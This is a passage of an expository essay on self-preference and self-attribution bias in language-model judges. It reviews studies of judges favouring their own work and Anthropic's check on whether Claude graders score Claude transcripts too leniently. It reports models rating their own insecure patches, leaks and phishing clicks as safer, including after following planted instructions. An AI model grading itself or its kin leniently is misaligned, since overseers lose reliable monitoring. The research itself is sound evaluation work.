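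The two labels may convey more than authorship. In the self-label condition, the judge read that it had made the selection "earlier as most useful" for writing a story, so part of the effect may come from the judge staying consistent with that supposed choice. The other label may lower marks simply because it mentions a language model. Chae and colleagues cite earlier work by Marioriyad and colleagues in which judges preferred work attributed to an expert over work attributed to an unspecified human, and preferred both to work attributed to a language model. The experiment had no third label naming a human author, which would have helped to separate bias against model-made work from self-preference.

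Chae and colleagues repeated the experiment on 90 research proposals that the same models had written. Another model, Claude Haiku 4.5, first rewrote all the proposals in a uniform style. The judges scored them from 1 to 10, and the researchers again paired proposals that a judge had rated about equally. Labeling a proposal as the judge's own raised its overall score by 0.20 points, novelty by 0.24 and excitement by 0.21. It lowered feasibility by 0.12 and had no clear effect on expected effectiveness.

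The overall shift is about 2% of the scale, much smaller than for the story elements. The self-label doesn't raise every mark, since the feasibility mark fell. Reviewers often see bold ideas as harder to carry out, so a judge that raises its mark for novelty might also lower its mark for feasibility.

### When the label is a product name

Chae and colleagues kept model names out of their labels because a name also carries a reputation. Saraf, Rezvani Boroujeni and colleagues (2025) had used real names in *Quantifying Label-Induced Bias in Large Language Model Self- and Cross-Evaluations*, and their results show the problem. ChatGPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4 each wrote a blog post of about 200 words for each of ten titles. All three then voted for the best post on each title and scored every post from 0 to 10 for coherence, informativeness and conciseness. They judged the posts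 with no labels, with true labels, and with two sets of false labels that rotated the names.

With no labels, each model voted for its own posts 45% to 50% of the time, compared with 33% for a random choice among three. With true labels, Claude's votes for its own posts rose from 47% to 60%, while Gemini's fell from 45% to 11%. When the researchers labelled Gemini's posts as Claude's, Gemini voted for them 51% of the time. Claude's votes for its own posts dropped to 18% when they were labelled as Gemini's.

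Under the first set of false labels in Saraf and colleagues' study, Gemini favoured posts labelled "Claude" and Claude favoured posts labelled "ChatGPT". These examples don't support the paper's claim that judges in this condition consistently favoured posts they believed to be their own. The results fit an effect of reputation better, since the name Claude raised scores and the name Gemini lowered them with every judge, including Gemini. A shared opinion of the two names could explain both Claude's apparent self-preference and Gemini's apparent harshness towards itself.

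The labels moved votes by up to 50 percentage points but scores by no more than 12, so names affected judges much more when they chose a winner than when they scored one post at a time. The sample is small, though, since all the votes concern the same ten titles. Saraf and colleagues also do not report varying the order in which a judge saw the posts.

### Anthropic's test on safety transcripts

Anthropic has a practical reason to test for this bias, because it uses Claude models to check other Claude models. Before a release, one Claude model reads transcripts of the new model at work and scores them for signs of misconduct. The system card for Claude Sonnet 4.6, a report on the model's abilities and safety tests, describes the risk that the grader might "intentionally or accidentally" collude with the new model by judging its transcripts too leniently.

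To measure how a grader's scores depend on which model it is told it is judging, Anthropic had a weaker model generate transcripts of an AI agent carrying out tasks. In some transcripts the agent did something unacceptable, such as giving itself extra permissions or misleading the user. The grader scored how safely the agent had behaved. The prompt attributed the transcript to either Claude or another leading model, and Anthropic compared the scores. The weaker model was not one of the graders, so no grader judged its own writing. Anthropic ran four variants of the test, some of which included a reminder in the grader's instructions that it was Claude.

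Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave measurably more lenient scores to transcripts attributed to Claude, especially after the reminder. Claude Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 favored those transcripts by less than 0.2 points on a ten-point scale. Sonnet 4.6 fell between the two groups, with a noticeable effect in three of the four variants. Anthropic reports in the system card for Claude Mythos Preview that an earlier version of that model showed a difference of less than 0.1 points, which was not statistically significant.

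Some of the leniency could again come from reputation. If a transcript is ambiguous, a grader might treat the name Claude as evidence about how the agent probably behaved. Saraf and colleagues found that ChatGPT and Gemini also responded favourably to that name. Testing other companies' graders in the same way would show how much of the leniency they share, but Anthropic describes results only for Claude graders. Reminding a grader that it is Claude adds nothing about how safely Claude models behave, so reputation alone should not make it more lenient after the reminder. For Haiku 4.5 and Sonnet 4.5, at least part of the effect therefore seems to depend on the grader's own assigned identity.

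A shift of 0.2 points will rarely change the overall picture, but it can matter near a cut-off. For the Sonnet 4.6 card, Anthropic had Sonnet 4.5, one of the two graders that showed clear favouritism in the labelled test, grade 1,000 transcripts for signs that the new model was deliberately underperforming on tests. A researcher then read every transcript that scored above zero for underperformance or at least 3 out of 10 for any other concern. If a lenient grader gave a borderline transcript a 2 instead of a 3, the researcher could miss it. Anthropic used Opus 4.5, which showed very little favouritism, for the broader audit of Sonnet 4.6's behaviour. When Anthropic compared Sonnet 4.6 with other companies' models, it averaged scores from three graders made by different developers.

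The test covers only one source of favouritism. Because a weaker model wrote all the transcripts, the scores can't reflect a grader's familiarity with its own model family's habits, or its tendency to overlook mistakes it would make itself. A grader that passes could still score real transcripts from its successor too leniently.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, released in June, also has a section on self-preference. The *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, released in September, has no section under that title, but its honesty tests include a section on "self-recognition bias".

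### Changing the judge's name

A product name identifies work as the judge's own only if the judge has information about which product it is. Some models in Lehr and colleagues' experiments lacked this information, so the researchers could give a model its real name, a rival's name or an invented one and see whether its preferences changed.

The study included 72 experiments on eight models, with about 41,000 queries in all. Most used a word-association task. The model received a list of 16 words, eight good ones such as "love" and "peace" and eight bad ones such as "hate" and "war", and had to write one of two model names after each. The score is the share of words paired in the model's favour, either a good word with its own name or a bad word with its rival's. A score of 50% shows no preference.

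In the ordinary chat products, GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4 scored between 87% and 98%. In one conversation, GPT-4o placed all eight good words beside GPT and all eight bad words beside Gemini, and gave "general perceived brand persona" as one reason. Claude sometimes refused to attach bad words to a competitor and gave itself all 16 words, good and bad. Lehr and colleagues excluded these answers as refusals. Including them lowers Claude's score against Gemini from 93% to 86%.

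The preference disappeared when the researchers ran GPT-4o through its programming interface (API), which most experiments use. It scored 51% against Claude and 53% against Gemini, neither significantly different from 50%. The likely reason was the system prompt, the instructions that a developer places before the user's message. ChatGPT's system prompt begins by telling the model that it is ChatGPT, while the plain API supplies no such line. When the researchers asked GPT-4o through the API which version of Claude it was, it routinely answered that it was based on Claude 2.0, but inside ChatGPT it corrected the false premise every time.

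Lehr and colleagues then added one line to the API's system prompt, identifying the model by either its real name or its rival's. They also invented a model called Kingo, supposedly made by a company called Ramp AI, so that no model could have learned anything good or bad about it. The table shows how often each model placed words in favour of its real name.

| Model | Names compared | Told its real name | Told it was the other model |
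|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | GPT and Gemini | 94% | 0.2% |
| GPT-4o | GPT and Claude | 91% | 0.4% |
| GPT-4o | GPT and Kingo | 92% | 0.1% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | Gemini and GPT | 99% | 56% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | Gemini and Claude | 90% | 12% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | Gemini and Kingo | 92% | 6% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Llama and Qwen | 64% | 6% |
| Qwen3 VL 235B | Qwen and Llama | 99% | 32% |
| DeepSeek v3.2 | DeepSeek and Mistral | 96% | 61% |
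| Mistral Large 3 | Mistral and DeepSeek | 91% | 39% |

In every row, the false name sharply reduced the model's preference for its real name, and in eight of the ten it reversed that preference. GPT-4o's weights were the same in all its runs, so its preference depended on the name in the prompt, not on which model was answering. In the two exceptions, Gemini 2.0 Flash stayed close to neutral when told it was ChatGPT, and DeepSeek still leaned towards its real name when told it was Mistral. These exceptions show that a name can also have some effect on preference regardless of which name the model is given.

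The preference extended to the companies. GPT-4o favoured OpenAI over Google in 98% of its word placements when told it was ChatGPT, and in 10% when told it was Gemini. However, it favoured Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, over OpenAI's, Sam Altman, under both names, though less strongly as ChatGPT. For well-known people, the model's learned associations outweighed its assigned identity.

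Earlier studies that showed judges the real model names may also have got such different results partly because the judges weren't told their own names. When Koo and colleagues revealed the names, GPT-4 picked its own answers far less often, and in the news-summary study swapped labels changed GPT-4's verdicts much more on one dataset than on the other. A judge that isn't told its name may treat "GPT-4" above a text only as a brand name. This explanation is less likely to apply to newer judges. When Lehr and colleagues used the API to ask four models that reason before answering (o3, o4-mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4) who they were, 314 of the 320 answers gave the right model family.

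### Priming and role-play

Simply mentioning a name in the prompt might make a model favour that name, an effect psychologists call priming. To test this, Lehr and colleagues gave models prompts such as "You are not ChatGPT". If the mention alone mattered, this prompt should raise the preference for GPT in much the same way as "You are ChatGPT".

The results depended on the wording. When the prompt told GPT-4o that it was not ChatGPT but "a different prominent large language model", it placed words in GPT's favour 42% of the time, compared with 77% when the same kind of prompt denied that it was Gemini. Both figures count against priming, in which mentioning a name makes the model favour it. A third wording gave similar results. But when the prompt denied that GPT-4o was ChatGPT "or any other model trained by OpenAI", without saying that it was a different model, it favoured GPT 50% of the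 time, compared with 38% when the prompt denied that it was Gemini. Under this wording, Gemini 2.0 Flash also leaned towards the name that the prompt had denied.

In two of the six comparisons, preferences shifted toward the name in the prompt, even though the prompt said the model was not the one named. Lehr and colleagues accept that priming may play some part, but note that these shifts were much smaller than those from assigning an identity. The two wordings that worked against priming also told the model that it was some other prominent model, which comes close to assigning it the second name because there were only two. The denials therefore show that an assigned identity can overcome priming, but they do not isolate either effect.

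The other possible explanation is role-play. A model told "You are Kingo" might write what a proud Kingo would write, as it would for any other character. Lehr and colleagues reasoned that a model playing a role should change its behaviour when the prompt changes the role, so they added an instruction to be "neutral and unbiased". GPT-4o's preference for its real name over Gemini fell only from 94% to 84%, although it also declined to answer 65 of 480 queries, having declined none before. Gemini 2.0 Flash hardly changed.

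This test is weaker than it looks. The task forbids random answers and makes the model choose between two names for every word, so the model needs some basis for choosing. Kingo's only information was that it was Kingo and that Ramp AI had made it. An instruction to be neutral does not supply another basis, though a neutral model could have split the words evenly. Failing to follow the instruction also doesn't show that there was no role, because a model can play a character and still be bad at obeying a second instruction about how the character should behave.

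A further experiment gave the models no role and no system prompt. They assigned the good and bad words to pronouns such as "I" and "me" or to alternatives such as "they" and "other". GPT-4o gave the good words to the first group and the bad words to the second 99.9% of the time, and Gemini 2.0 Flash did so 78% of the time. Lehr and colleagues conclude that the models already associate "me" with "good", and that a name in the prompt directs this association to a particular model.

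That would explain how an invented name can acquire good associations at once. But Lehr and colleagues suggest that their pronoun result may reflect how people write, since models learn word associations from human text and people generally write favourably about themselves. If so, the pronoun test measures a pattern that models have learned from human writing, and it doesn't show whether a model treats its assigned name as a role.

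### From word lists to decisions

Word lists give a model little other information, so Lehr and colleagues also tested decisions that came with a page of relevant facts. The tests covered a candidate for a marketing job who praised one AI model and dismissed another, security software built on one of the two models, and the safety of a hospital chatbot. In each test, the model gave four ratings on a 7-point scale. The table shows GPT-4o's average ratings when the two models were GPT and Gemini.

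| What GPT-4o rated | As ChatGPT: GPT version | As ChatGPT: Gemini version | As Gemini: GPT version | As Gemini: Gemini version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Job candidate | 5.17 | 4.98 | 5.05 | 5.12 |
| Security software | 5.74 | 5.62 | 5.60 | 5.88 |
| Hospital chatbot | 4.77 | 4.61 | 4.57 | 5.12 |

Under each name, GPT-4o gave the higher rating to the version linked with that name. The gaps range from 0.07 to 0.55 points, far smaller than the near-total reversals on the word lists. GPT-4o did this in all 12 of its comparisons, including those against Claude, and Gemini 2.0 Flash did so in 8 of 12. Under its real name, Gemini showed no preference for security software built on Gemini, and it rated a hospital chatbot built on Claude as slightly safer than one built on Gemini.

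Models tend to use only a narrow band of a rating scale, so even a small gap between ratings can decide which option wins. Lehr and colleagues calculated that a random rating for the option linked with the assigned name would beat a random rating for the other option 65.6% of the time, compared with 50% for an unbiased model. In the six comparisons with Claude that they repeated with an instruction to be neutral and unbiased, the figure fell only from 66.1% to 64.9%.

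Anthropic has also measured "self-preferential bias", a model's tendency to favour itself in decisions, using Bloom, an open-source tool it released in December 2025. Bloom uses language models to write test scenarios for a chosen behaviour, run them and grade the results. It ranked the models in the same order as an earlier test in the system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5, with Sonnet 4.5 the least biased. Claude Sonnet 4 became less biased when it had more room to reason, mostly because it more often identified a conflict of interest and declined to judge its own option, not because it chose more evenly among the options.

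A Claude model did the grading in Bloom, so the grades could be affected by the same bias they were meant to measure. If the grader was lenient towards transcripts it took to be Claude's, Claude models would look less self-preferring than they are. This would have little effect on how Claude models ranked against one another if the leniency was about the same for each, but it would matter more in a comparison with models from other companies.

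## Commitment: judging what one has just done in the same conversation

When a coding assistant rates a patch (a proposed change to a program) in the same session that produced it, the patch appears in the conversation as the assistant's own earlier turn. This position marks the patch as the assistant's work without any label, and it can change the score.

Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026) named the effect in *Self-Attribution Bias*. A model shows self-attribution bias if it judges an action as more correct or less risky when the conversation presents the action as its own than when a user supplies the same action in a fresh conversation. Self-preference involves a choice between different texts, whereas self-attribution bias is a difference between two scores for the same action. If a model gives a patch 3 out of 10 in a fresh conversation and 6 when the patch is in its own previous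 turn, the patch's quality and style can't explain the difference.

Khullar and colleagues used three arrangements. In the fresh-conversation arrangement, the user presents the action and asks for a score. In the previous-turn arrangement, the action appears as the assistant's turn, and the user then asks the assistant to rate it. In the same-turn arrangement, the model writes the action and its score in a single response. The study covered ten models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI.

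### Code and computer use

For their main test of correctness, Khullar and colleagues had models write patches for problems from SWE-bench, a collection of real bug reports from open-source software. The researchers chose problems that a weaker model had failed to solve, so that plausible but wrong patches would be common. Each project's own tests determined which patches worked, and the models rated the patches without seeing the results.

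The study uses AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) to measure how well the ratings separate working patches from broken ones. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen working patch gets a higher rating than a randomly chosen broken one, counting ties as half. A judge that guesses scores 0.5, and a judge that rates every working patch above every broken one scores 1.

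GPT-5's ratings of its own patches had an AUROC of 0.99 in a fresh conversation, 0.92 when the patch was in a previous turn, and 0.89 when it wrote and rated the patch in the same turn. If 100 working patches were each paired with 100 broken ones, GPT-5 would misorder about 100 of the 10,000 pairs in a fresh conversation, 800 when the patch was in a previous turn, and 1,100 in the same turn. An AUROC of 0.99 is very high for a judge that can't run the tests, so many of the broken patches were probably easy to spot.

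The loss came mainly from GPT-5's own broken patches, whose ratings rose more than those of its working ones. If every rating had risen by the same amount, the order would have stayed the same, and a developer could have corrected for the bias by requiring a higher score. Working patches may have gained less partly because their ratings were already near the top of the scale.

Khullar and colleagues then tested judgments of security. They planted misleading instructions in the code the models worked on, and kept only the patches in which a model had followed them and written insecure code. Models rated these patches as less risky when the patches appeared as their own work. In one setting, this made a model five times as likely to approve an insecure patch.

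The computer-use tests used 200 written scenarios, half about phishing or scam emails, and a simulated office in which a model could leak confidential documents by email. In the office simulation, Claude Opus 4 sometimes rated a leak 9 or 10 out of 10 for risk in a fresh conversation and 0 when the leak was its own earlier action. Large reversals in the other direction were five to ten times less common. An earlier version of the work, *Language Models Rate Their Own Actions As Safer*, reported that models rated clicking a phishing link as 20% less risky after the researchers had made them click it. The computer-use averages may overstate the bias, because the researchers left out cases in which a model refused to accept that it had taken the harmful action.

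### A model's own work and inserted work

In some tests, Khullar and colleagues placed another model's patch in the judge's previous turn, as if the judge had written it. On the coding tasks, the bias was strongest when the judge and author really were the same model, and it often disappeared when they were different models. Claude Sonnet 4 rated GPT-5's patches with an AUROC of 0.99 in both setups that presented them as its own.

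A developer who wants to know whether a model can monitor itself will usually test it on stored examples written by people or other models. The model might score 0.99 on that test and still do clearly worse when it checks work it has just produced.

The pattern is less regular outside coding. The phishing scenarios were all written in advance, yet the models still rated the actions as less risky when the conversation presented them as the model's own. On stored essays about ethical questions, the paper's appendix shows that seven of the ten models were on average harsher on essays presented as their own, although the main text describes shifts in a model's own favour as more common on this task. The average shifts ranged from 0.74 points in the model's favour for Claude 3.5 Haiku to 2.42 points against it for Gemma 3 27B.

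Khullar and colleagues varied how much hidden reasoning Claude Sonnet 4 could do before rating the risk of code, and found no consistent change in the bias, though in some cases it weakened with longer reasoning.

### Errors that models correct only for other people

Tsui (2025), in *Self-Correction Bench*, had found a similar asymmetry in how models handle mistakes. In one version of the test, a user's message contains a wrong answer, such as 1 + 1 = 3, and the model replies to it. In the other, the same wrong answer is already in the model's own response, and the model continues from there. Tsui then compares how often the model ends up with the right answer:

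blind spot = 1 − (success after its own mistake) / (success after the user's mistake)

If a model recovers 80% of the time after a user's mistake and 28% of the time after the same mistake in its own turn, its blind spot is 65%, the relative drop in its recovery rate. The blind spot averaged 64.5% across 14 open models without special training in reasoning. The models could evidently have corrected many of the errors they left in their own responses.

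In this test, unlike the one by Khullar and colleagues, nobody asks the model to check its own answer. A model replying to a user's message has a chance to disagree, but a model that has just written an answer can simply stop. The blind spot therefore reflects whether a model starts checking at all, as well as how leniently it checks. Adding the word "Wait" after the wrong answer reduced the blind spot by 89.3% on average, which is consistent with models failing to start checking.

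Tsui traces the blind spot to training data. In ordinary collections of example conversations, the typical response contains no word like "wait" or "however" that could introduce a correction. In collections generated by reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, the typical response contains between 30 and 170 such words. Reasoning models had little or no blind spot, and further training on 5,306 examples containing corrections cut Llama 3.1 8B's blind spot by 76%. These results are compatible with the finding that extra reasoning failed to remove self-attribution bias, because a model may readily catch an arithmetic slip while working out an answer and still be lenient when it rates a finished patch.

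Most of the errors in these tests were inserted, and the effect is harder to measure on errors that models make themselves. When Tsui presented models' own uncorrected mistakes as a user's, the models caught only 4.3% to 10.8% of them. Tsui treats this as a lower bound on the errors they could have caught in their own work. They may have lacked the knowledge to catch the rest.

Guey and Bougault (2026), in *Self-Preference Is Weak or Absent in Verifiable Instruction-Following Revision*, found no sign that models defend their own drafts. Four mid-range models wrote texts that broke a checkable instruction, such as to use only capital letters. Each model then decided, in the same conversation, whether to accept an edit that a program had confirmed would fix the problem. Models rejected 15.3% of these edits in the original conversation, while models that saw the drafts in a fresh conversation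 rejected 20.4%. The difference of 5.1 points had a 95% confidence interval from 12.9 points fewer rejections in the original conversation to 2.7 points more.

The comparison is imperfect because the fresh judge always came from a different model family, and some families were much stricter than others. With 85 drafts, the study could also have missed a modest effect. Still, the result is plausible alongside the coding results, because a model can see from a proposed edit where the fault is, while a model rating its own patch has to find the fault itself.

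### Bias over rounds of self-revision

An older study seems to show that a model's bias grows as it keeps working on the same text. Xu, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Pride and Prejudice*, had six models write an answer, criticise it and revise it, for up to ten rounds. A graduate student marked samples of three models' Yoruba-to-English translations on a scale from −25 to 0, where 0 is a perfect translation. GPT-4's marks for its own translations were 8.06 points too generous at the start and 14.6 after ten rounds. The gap grew from 9.62 to 17.6 points for Gemini and from 19.6 to 21.9 for GPT-3.5. The human marks showed no measurable improvement in the translations.

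Selection can explain this growth without commitment. At each step the model saw only the latest text or criticism, and the procedure kept a revision only if the model scored it higher than the version before. This favours revisions whose faults the model overlooks, so the surviving texts are increasingly ones it overrates. In another experiment that supports this reading, Xu and colleagues had Llama 2 7B produce several translations independently and choose the best, without any revising. Its excess rose from 8.75 points with one translation to 20.9 with 32 to choose from.

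### Why the score changes

One explanation is that language models tend to continue a text consistently. In ordinary writing, people seldom call something dangerous right after doing it, so a low risk score is the more natural continuation. If this were the only cause, any action placed in the assistant's turn would get a lower risk score, whoever had written it. The results from the phishing scenarios fit this explanation, but those from the coding tasks mostly don't.

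In *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change*, Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025) tested how seeing its earlier answer affects a model's final choice. Their main model, Google's Gemma 3 12B, chose between two possible latitudes for a city. A second prompt showed or hid this first answer, sometimes added advice from a fictitious second model, and asked for a final choice. Gemma changed its answer 32.5% of the time when the first answer was hidden and 13.1% of the time when it was visible. When the answer was visible and there was no advice, Gemma never changed it, and its confidence rose without any new information.

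Gemma did not simply copy its first answer. On a very easy task, picking the even number out of two, the researchers replaced its first answer with the wrong one, and it switched away from that answer 74.5% of the time. Another experiment changed only the claimed source of the first answer. When the prompt attributed the answer to another model, Gemma departed from it about as often when the answer was visible (33.2%) as when it was hidden (31.3%). Gemma's commitment to a visible answer therefore depends on taking the answer as its own, and can't be explained by consistency with the text in the prompt.

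Self-recognition could explain why the bias on coding tasks is strongest for a model's own patches. *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that leading models can distinguish their own past output from text that researchers have inserted in their turns better than chance, sometimes through superficial cues such as style or formatting. A model that detects an inserted patch may not treat it as its own work. But recognition can't be the whole explanation, because the judge also sees its own patch in the fresh conversation and isn't lenient there. St. Amand and colleagues even found that models recognise their own text better when a user supplies it. Shared blind spots can't be the cause either, because a model that overlooks a bug both when writing and when reviewing will overlook it whether the patch is in the same conversation or a fresh one.

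A reader commenting on the forum post of *Self-Attribution Bias* suggested that the bias may also come partly from the rated work appearing twice in the prompt. Repetition might raise scores somewhat, but it would also do so for inserted patches, which often showed no bias.

The pattern also resembles human behaviour. People tend to invest further in a failing course of action because they chose it (commitment bias) and to remember a chosen option as better than it was (choice-supportive bias). *Kernels of Selfhood* (2025) looked for something similar in GPT-4o. After writing an essay for or against Vladimir Putin, the model shifted its stated opinion, and the shift was much larger when the prompt gave it an apparent choice of which essay to write. The paper argues that the presence of the essay in the prompt would not predict this difference. However, when the model is offered a choice,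 the conversation also contains a record of it choosing a side, and that text could affect the later opinion.

Theories of the human biases refer to discomfort at inconsistency or the effort saved by not reopening a decision, but none of these experiments measures anything like that in a model. Models learn from text written by people who have these biases, and Tsui's results suggest that the makeup of the training data can create or remove much of the effect. The resemblance to the human biases therefore describes the pattern well but is weak evidence about its cause. The account that fits most of the results is that a model examines work less critically when the conversation presents it as the model's own, and that the effect is strongest when the work also resembles what the model would have written.

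### Stated and implied authorship

Khullar and colleagues also tested whether telling the judge who wrote the work is enough to produce the bias. In fresh conversations, they described the same insecure patches as the judge's own, as another model's, or without naming an author. Each model's average ratings typically differed by no more than 0.5 points on a ten-point scale across these descriptions. They conclude that stated authorship does not reliably produce the bias, while authorship implied by the conversation does. But Chae and colleagues found that authorship labels alone raised or lowered the scores given by all ten of their judges.

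The two results differ less than they appear to. Chae and colleagues found that labels moved scores by about 7% of the scale for story elements and about 2% for research proposals. Khullar and colleagues regard a spread of up to 0.5 points on a 0-to-10 scale, or 5%, as negligible. The effect for proposals would fall within that range, and the effect for story elements only slightly outside it.

The baselines differ as well. Chae and colleagues compared a self-label with an other-label, always in a fresh prompt, and collected enough ratings to detect a small difference. Khullar and colleagues mainly compared a fresh conversation with the judge's own turn, and the effect of the wording looks minor next to the shifts they found there. Chae and colleagues placed no work in the judge's earlier turns, so their study can't show how large the implied effect would be for stories.

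Differences between the tasks may explain the rest. A competent judge can find evidence of the flaw in an insecure patch however the patch is labeled, but nothing in a list of story elements settles how original it is. Chae and colleagues say they don't know whether their effect extends to tasks with a checkable answer.

Two studies of changing answers suggest that telling a model it wrote an argument can pull it away from an answer it has just given in the same conversation. In *Who Flips?*, Nikeghbal, Kargaran and colleagues (2026) had seven models answer multiple-choice questions and then showed them an argument for a wrong option. Models that had answered correctly abandoned the right answer 48.7% of the time on average. When the prompt added that the model itself had produced the argument in an earlier session, the figure rose by 7.1 percentage points. The increase ranged from 0.5 points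 for Llama 3.1 8B, which nearly always gave way even without that statement, to 18.7 for Qwen3.5 4B.

*Beyond Sycophancy* (Wang and Koch, 2026) used 78 moral dilemmas, which have no agreed answers. Wang and Koch inserted a position that the model had not preferred and attributed it to the model itself, to the user or to another AI. GPT-4o adopted the position in 91% of cases when it was attributed to GPT-4o itself, 44% when it was attributed to the user and 17% when it was attributed to another AI. The gap between the rates for the model itself and for another AI was much smaller in newer models, ranging from 5 percentage points for GPT-5.4 to 27 for Qwen 3.7 Max. Most of the effect depended on the word "your" in the phrase "your previous answer".

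Both studies count how often a model changes its answer. When a model is almost as likely to give one answer as another, a small influence can change its answer but would barely move an average rating. That may be why stated authorship appears to have a larger effect in these studies than in the test on insecure code.

Hiding authors' names removes only the explicit cue to authorship. If a model judges its work in the conversation where it wrote it, the order of the turns still implies that it is the author. A fresh conversation removes that cue too, but *Cross-Context Review* (Song, 2026) found that reviewers in a fresh session did not do significantly better than a single review in the original session.

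## Interest: whether favouring oneself shows a stake

People who mark their own work generously usually have something to gain, if only in reputation. Language models do the same in some settings, especially when a label or the conversation presents the work as theirs. Whether they have anything to gain depends on what counts as an interest.

### Interests, bias and conflicts of interest

An interest is something that can go better or worse for the one who has it. Feinberg (1974), in *The Rights of Animals and Unborn Generations*, used the Taj Mahal as an example of something without interests. Custodians may keep the building in good repair for the sake of national pride or art lovers, but not for its own sake. Feinberg thought it had no good of its own because mere things have no "conative life", by which he meant wishes, desires and hopes, but also unconscious drives, aims and goals, and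 even latent tendencies and directions of growth. A dog has appetites and simple purposes, so a trustee who manages money left to a dog is looking after the dog's own interests.

Feinberg's list is so broad that "aims" and "goals", read literally, might cover the objective of a chess program. Later in the essay he excluded plants because he held that an interest requires at least rudimentary cognition. *Preferences, Health, Interests and Value* distinguishes two meanings of "interest". An interest may be what a being desires, or would desire under ideal conditions. Or having interests may mean having a good or a well-being, in which case many things without consciousness have them. The article belongs to a dispute in environmental ethics over whether philosophers who extend moral concern to all living things can consistently deny it to machines. An engine, for example, runs badly without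 oil, so oil is in some sense good for it.

In 1983, the philosopher Tom Regan also distinguished taking an interest in something from having an interest in it. Smokers take an interest in cigarettes, which are bad for them, and babies have an interest in being vaccinated but don't take an interest in it. A judge's verdicts might show that it takes an interest in its own work, in the thin sense that it tends to choose that work. They don't show that the judge benefits when its work wins.

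A conflict of interest, unlike a bias, exists whether or not anyone's judgement suffers. The National Academies' *Principles for Identifying and Assessing Conflicts of Interest*, written for American medicine and drawing on the political theorist Dennis Thompson, describes it as a situation in which a secondary interest, such as money or recognition, could distort someone's judgement about a primary one, such as a patient's welfare. The committee advises against investigating motives, because outsiders usually can't establish them and a serious attempt would be intrusive.

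A reviewer who owns shares in a drug company has a conflict of interest even if every review is fair, while an examiner who unknowingly rewards neat handwriting is biased without having a conflict of interest. Studies of self-preference measure bias. In the usual experiment, the model is unaffected by which summary wins, so it has no obvious secondary interest. Its developer may have one, for instance if the company plans to advertise the result.

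### The argument for a lasting stake

Someone who thinks that self-preference reveals a stake could argue as follows:

1. The judge favours the work because it is its own.
2. To favour something because it is one's own is to favour it for one's own sake.
3. Only something that has interests can do anything for its own sake.
4. The interest must belong to something that lasts, because the judge shows the same favour in one conversation after another.

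By this argument, the judge would have an interest that outlasts any single conversation. Each step sounds reasonable when the judge is a person, which is probably much of the argument's appeal.

### Whether ownership is the reason

A model may favour its own output because it produced it, or because it prefers certain features of the text and would rate another model's text with those features just as highly. The argument that self-preference shows a stake requires the first reason, but many of the results on unlabelled text point to the second.

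Ansari and colleagues describe the bias of their medical judges as an affinity for the model's own output, not recognition of it. *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* separated each model's general appeal to all choosers from any extra preference its own model showed for its writing, which came to about 2 percentage points. Of the 120 possible ways to match the study's five writers with its five choosers, 17 produced a figure at least as large. The study would very probably have detected an extra preference of 5 points. The models' shared preference for model-written text was much larger. Each of the five models chose GPT-4's product descriptions at least 77% of the time, while people chose them 36% of the time.

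Results on code are similar. In *Style, Not Self* (2026), models compared solutions to short programming tasks without knowing who had written them. Claude favoured its own solutions over DeepSeek's, but the preference disappeared once the code was normalised to remove surface differences. DeepSeek, which writes terse code, preferred the other model's solution in every pairing.

A judge does sometimes favour work because the prompt labels it as the judge's own or includes it in the judge's earlier turns. This favour depends on how the prompt presents the work, and the prompt may be wrong about who wrote it. The evidence therefore supports a weaker claim than the one the argument depends on: judges tend to favour work with certain features, and some also favour work that the prompt presents as theirs.

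### Favouring one's own without seeking a gain

People can favour something because it is their own without doing so for their own benefit. In 1968 the psychologist Robert Zajonc reported that people rated invented words and unfamiliar characters more favourably the more often they had seen them. In a later experiment with William Kunst-Wilson, people preferred shapes they had been shown before, even though the shapes had appeared too briefly for them to recognise afterwards. This "mere exposure" effect would make people fond of their own turns of phrase, which they meet often, without any thought of advantage. It is also the closest human parallel to a judge that favours predictable text without recognising it.

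Ownership can have a similar effect. In 1992 James Beggan found that people rated a small object, such as a drink holder, more highly if they had just received it as a gift. A second experiment ruled out the explanation that owners had simply looked at the object more. Owners didn't have to calculate any benefit to favour the object, but Beggan concluded from a third experiment that the effect came from a wish to see oneself in a good light, which is still a motive, though a modest one.

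Henri Tajfel and colleagues went further in 1971 by making the groups almost meaningless. They told schoolboys in Bristol that they had been sorted into two groups by how they estimated numbers of dots or by which of two painters they liked, but assigned them at random. Each boy then shared out small sums between anonymous members of the two groups, never including himself, and tended to favour his own group. Some boys accepted a smaller total for their group to get further ahead of the other one. However, each boy received whatever the others had allotted to him, so he may have expected members of his group to return the favour. Jacob Rabbie and colleagues later found that people gave more to the other group when their own payment depended on that group alone.

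Researchers have disagreed for decades about whether people who flatter themselves are motivated to do so. People commonly credit their successes to ability and effort and blame their failures on circumstances. In 1975 Dale Miller and Michael Ross argued that ordinary reasoning could produce this whole pattern without any wish to protect one's self-esteem. People generally intend and expect to succeed, so they tend to see success as the result of what they did, whereas failure surprises them and they look for an outside cause.

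In a 1990 review, Ziva Kunda argued that motivation can bias reasoning, citing studies that varied what people stood to lose. In one, people read an article reporting that caffeine was dangerous for women. Women who drank a lot of coffee found it less convincing than women who drank little, while men showed no such difference. The difference among women appeared only when the article described the danger as serious. Everyone had read the same kind of evidence, so expectations alone could hardly explain why people's doubts depended on how much the danger threatened them.

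The human findings show that favouring one's own things is weak evidence of seeking a gain. They don't show that people who do so lack interests, and the habit of thinking well of oneself may serve those interests. Lehr and colleagues note that psychologists usually explain human self-love by its benefits for survival, and that language models have not gone through comparable selection. The weakness of the evidence matters more for models, because the argument infers their interests from the favouring itself, while there is plenty of independent evidence that people have interests.

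### The case for a thin self-regard

Some people think language models have real self-regard. Their best argument starts from the association between "me" and "good" that Lehr and colleagues found even without assigning the model a name, though they say it does not imply sentience or a human sense of self. On this view, a model has a standing tendency to think well of whatever it takes itself to be, whether or not it gains anything by doing so.

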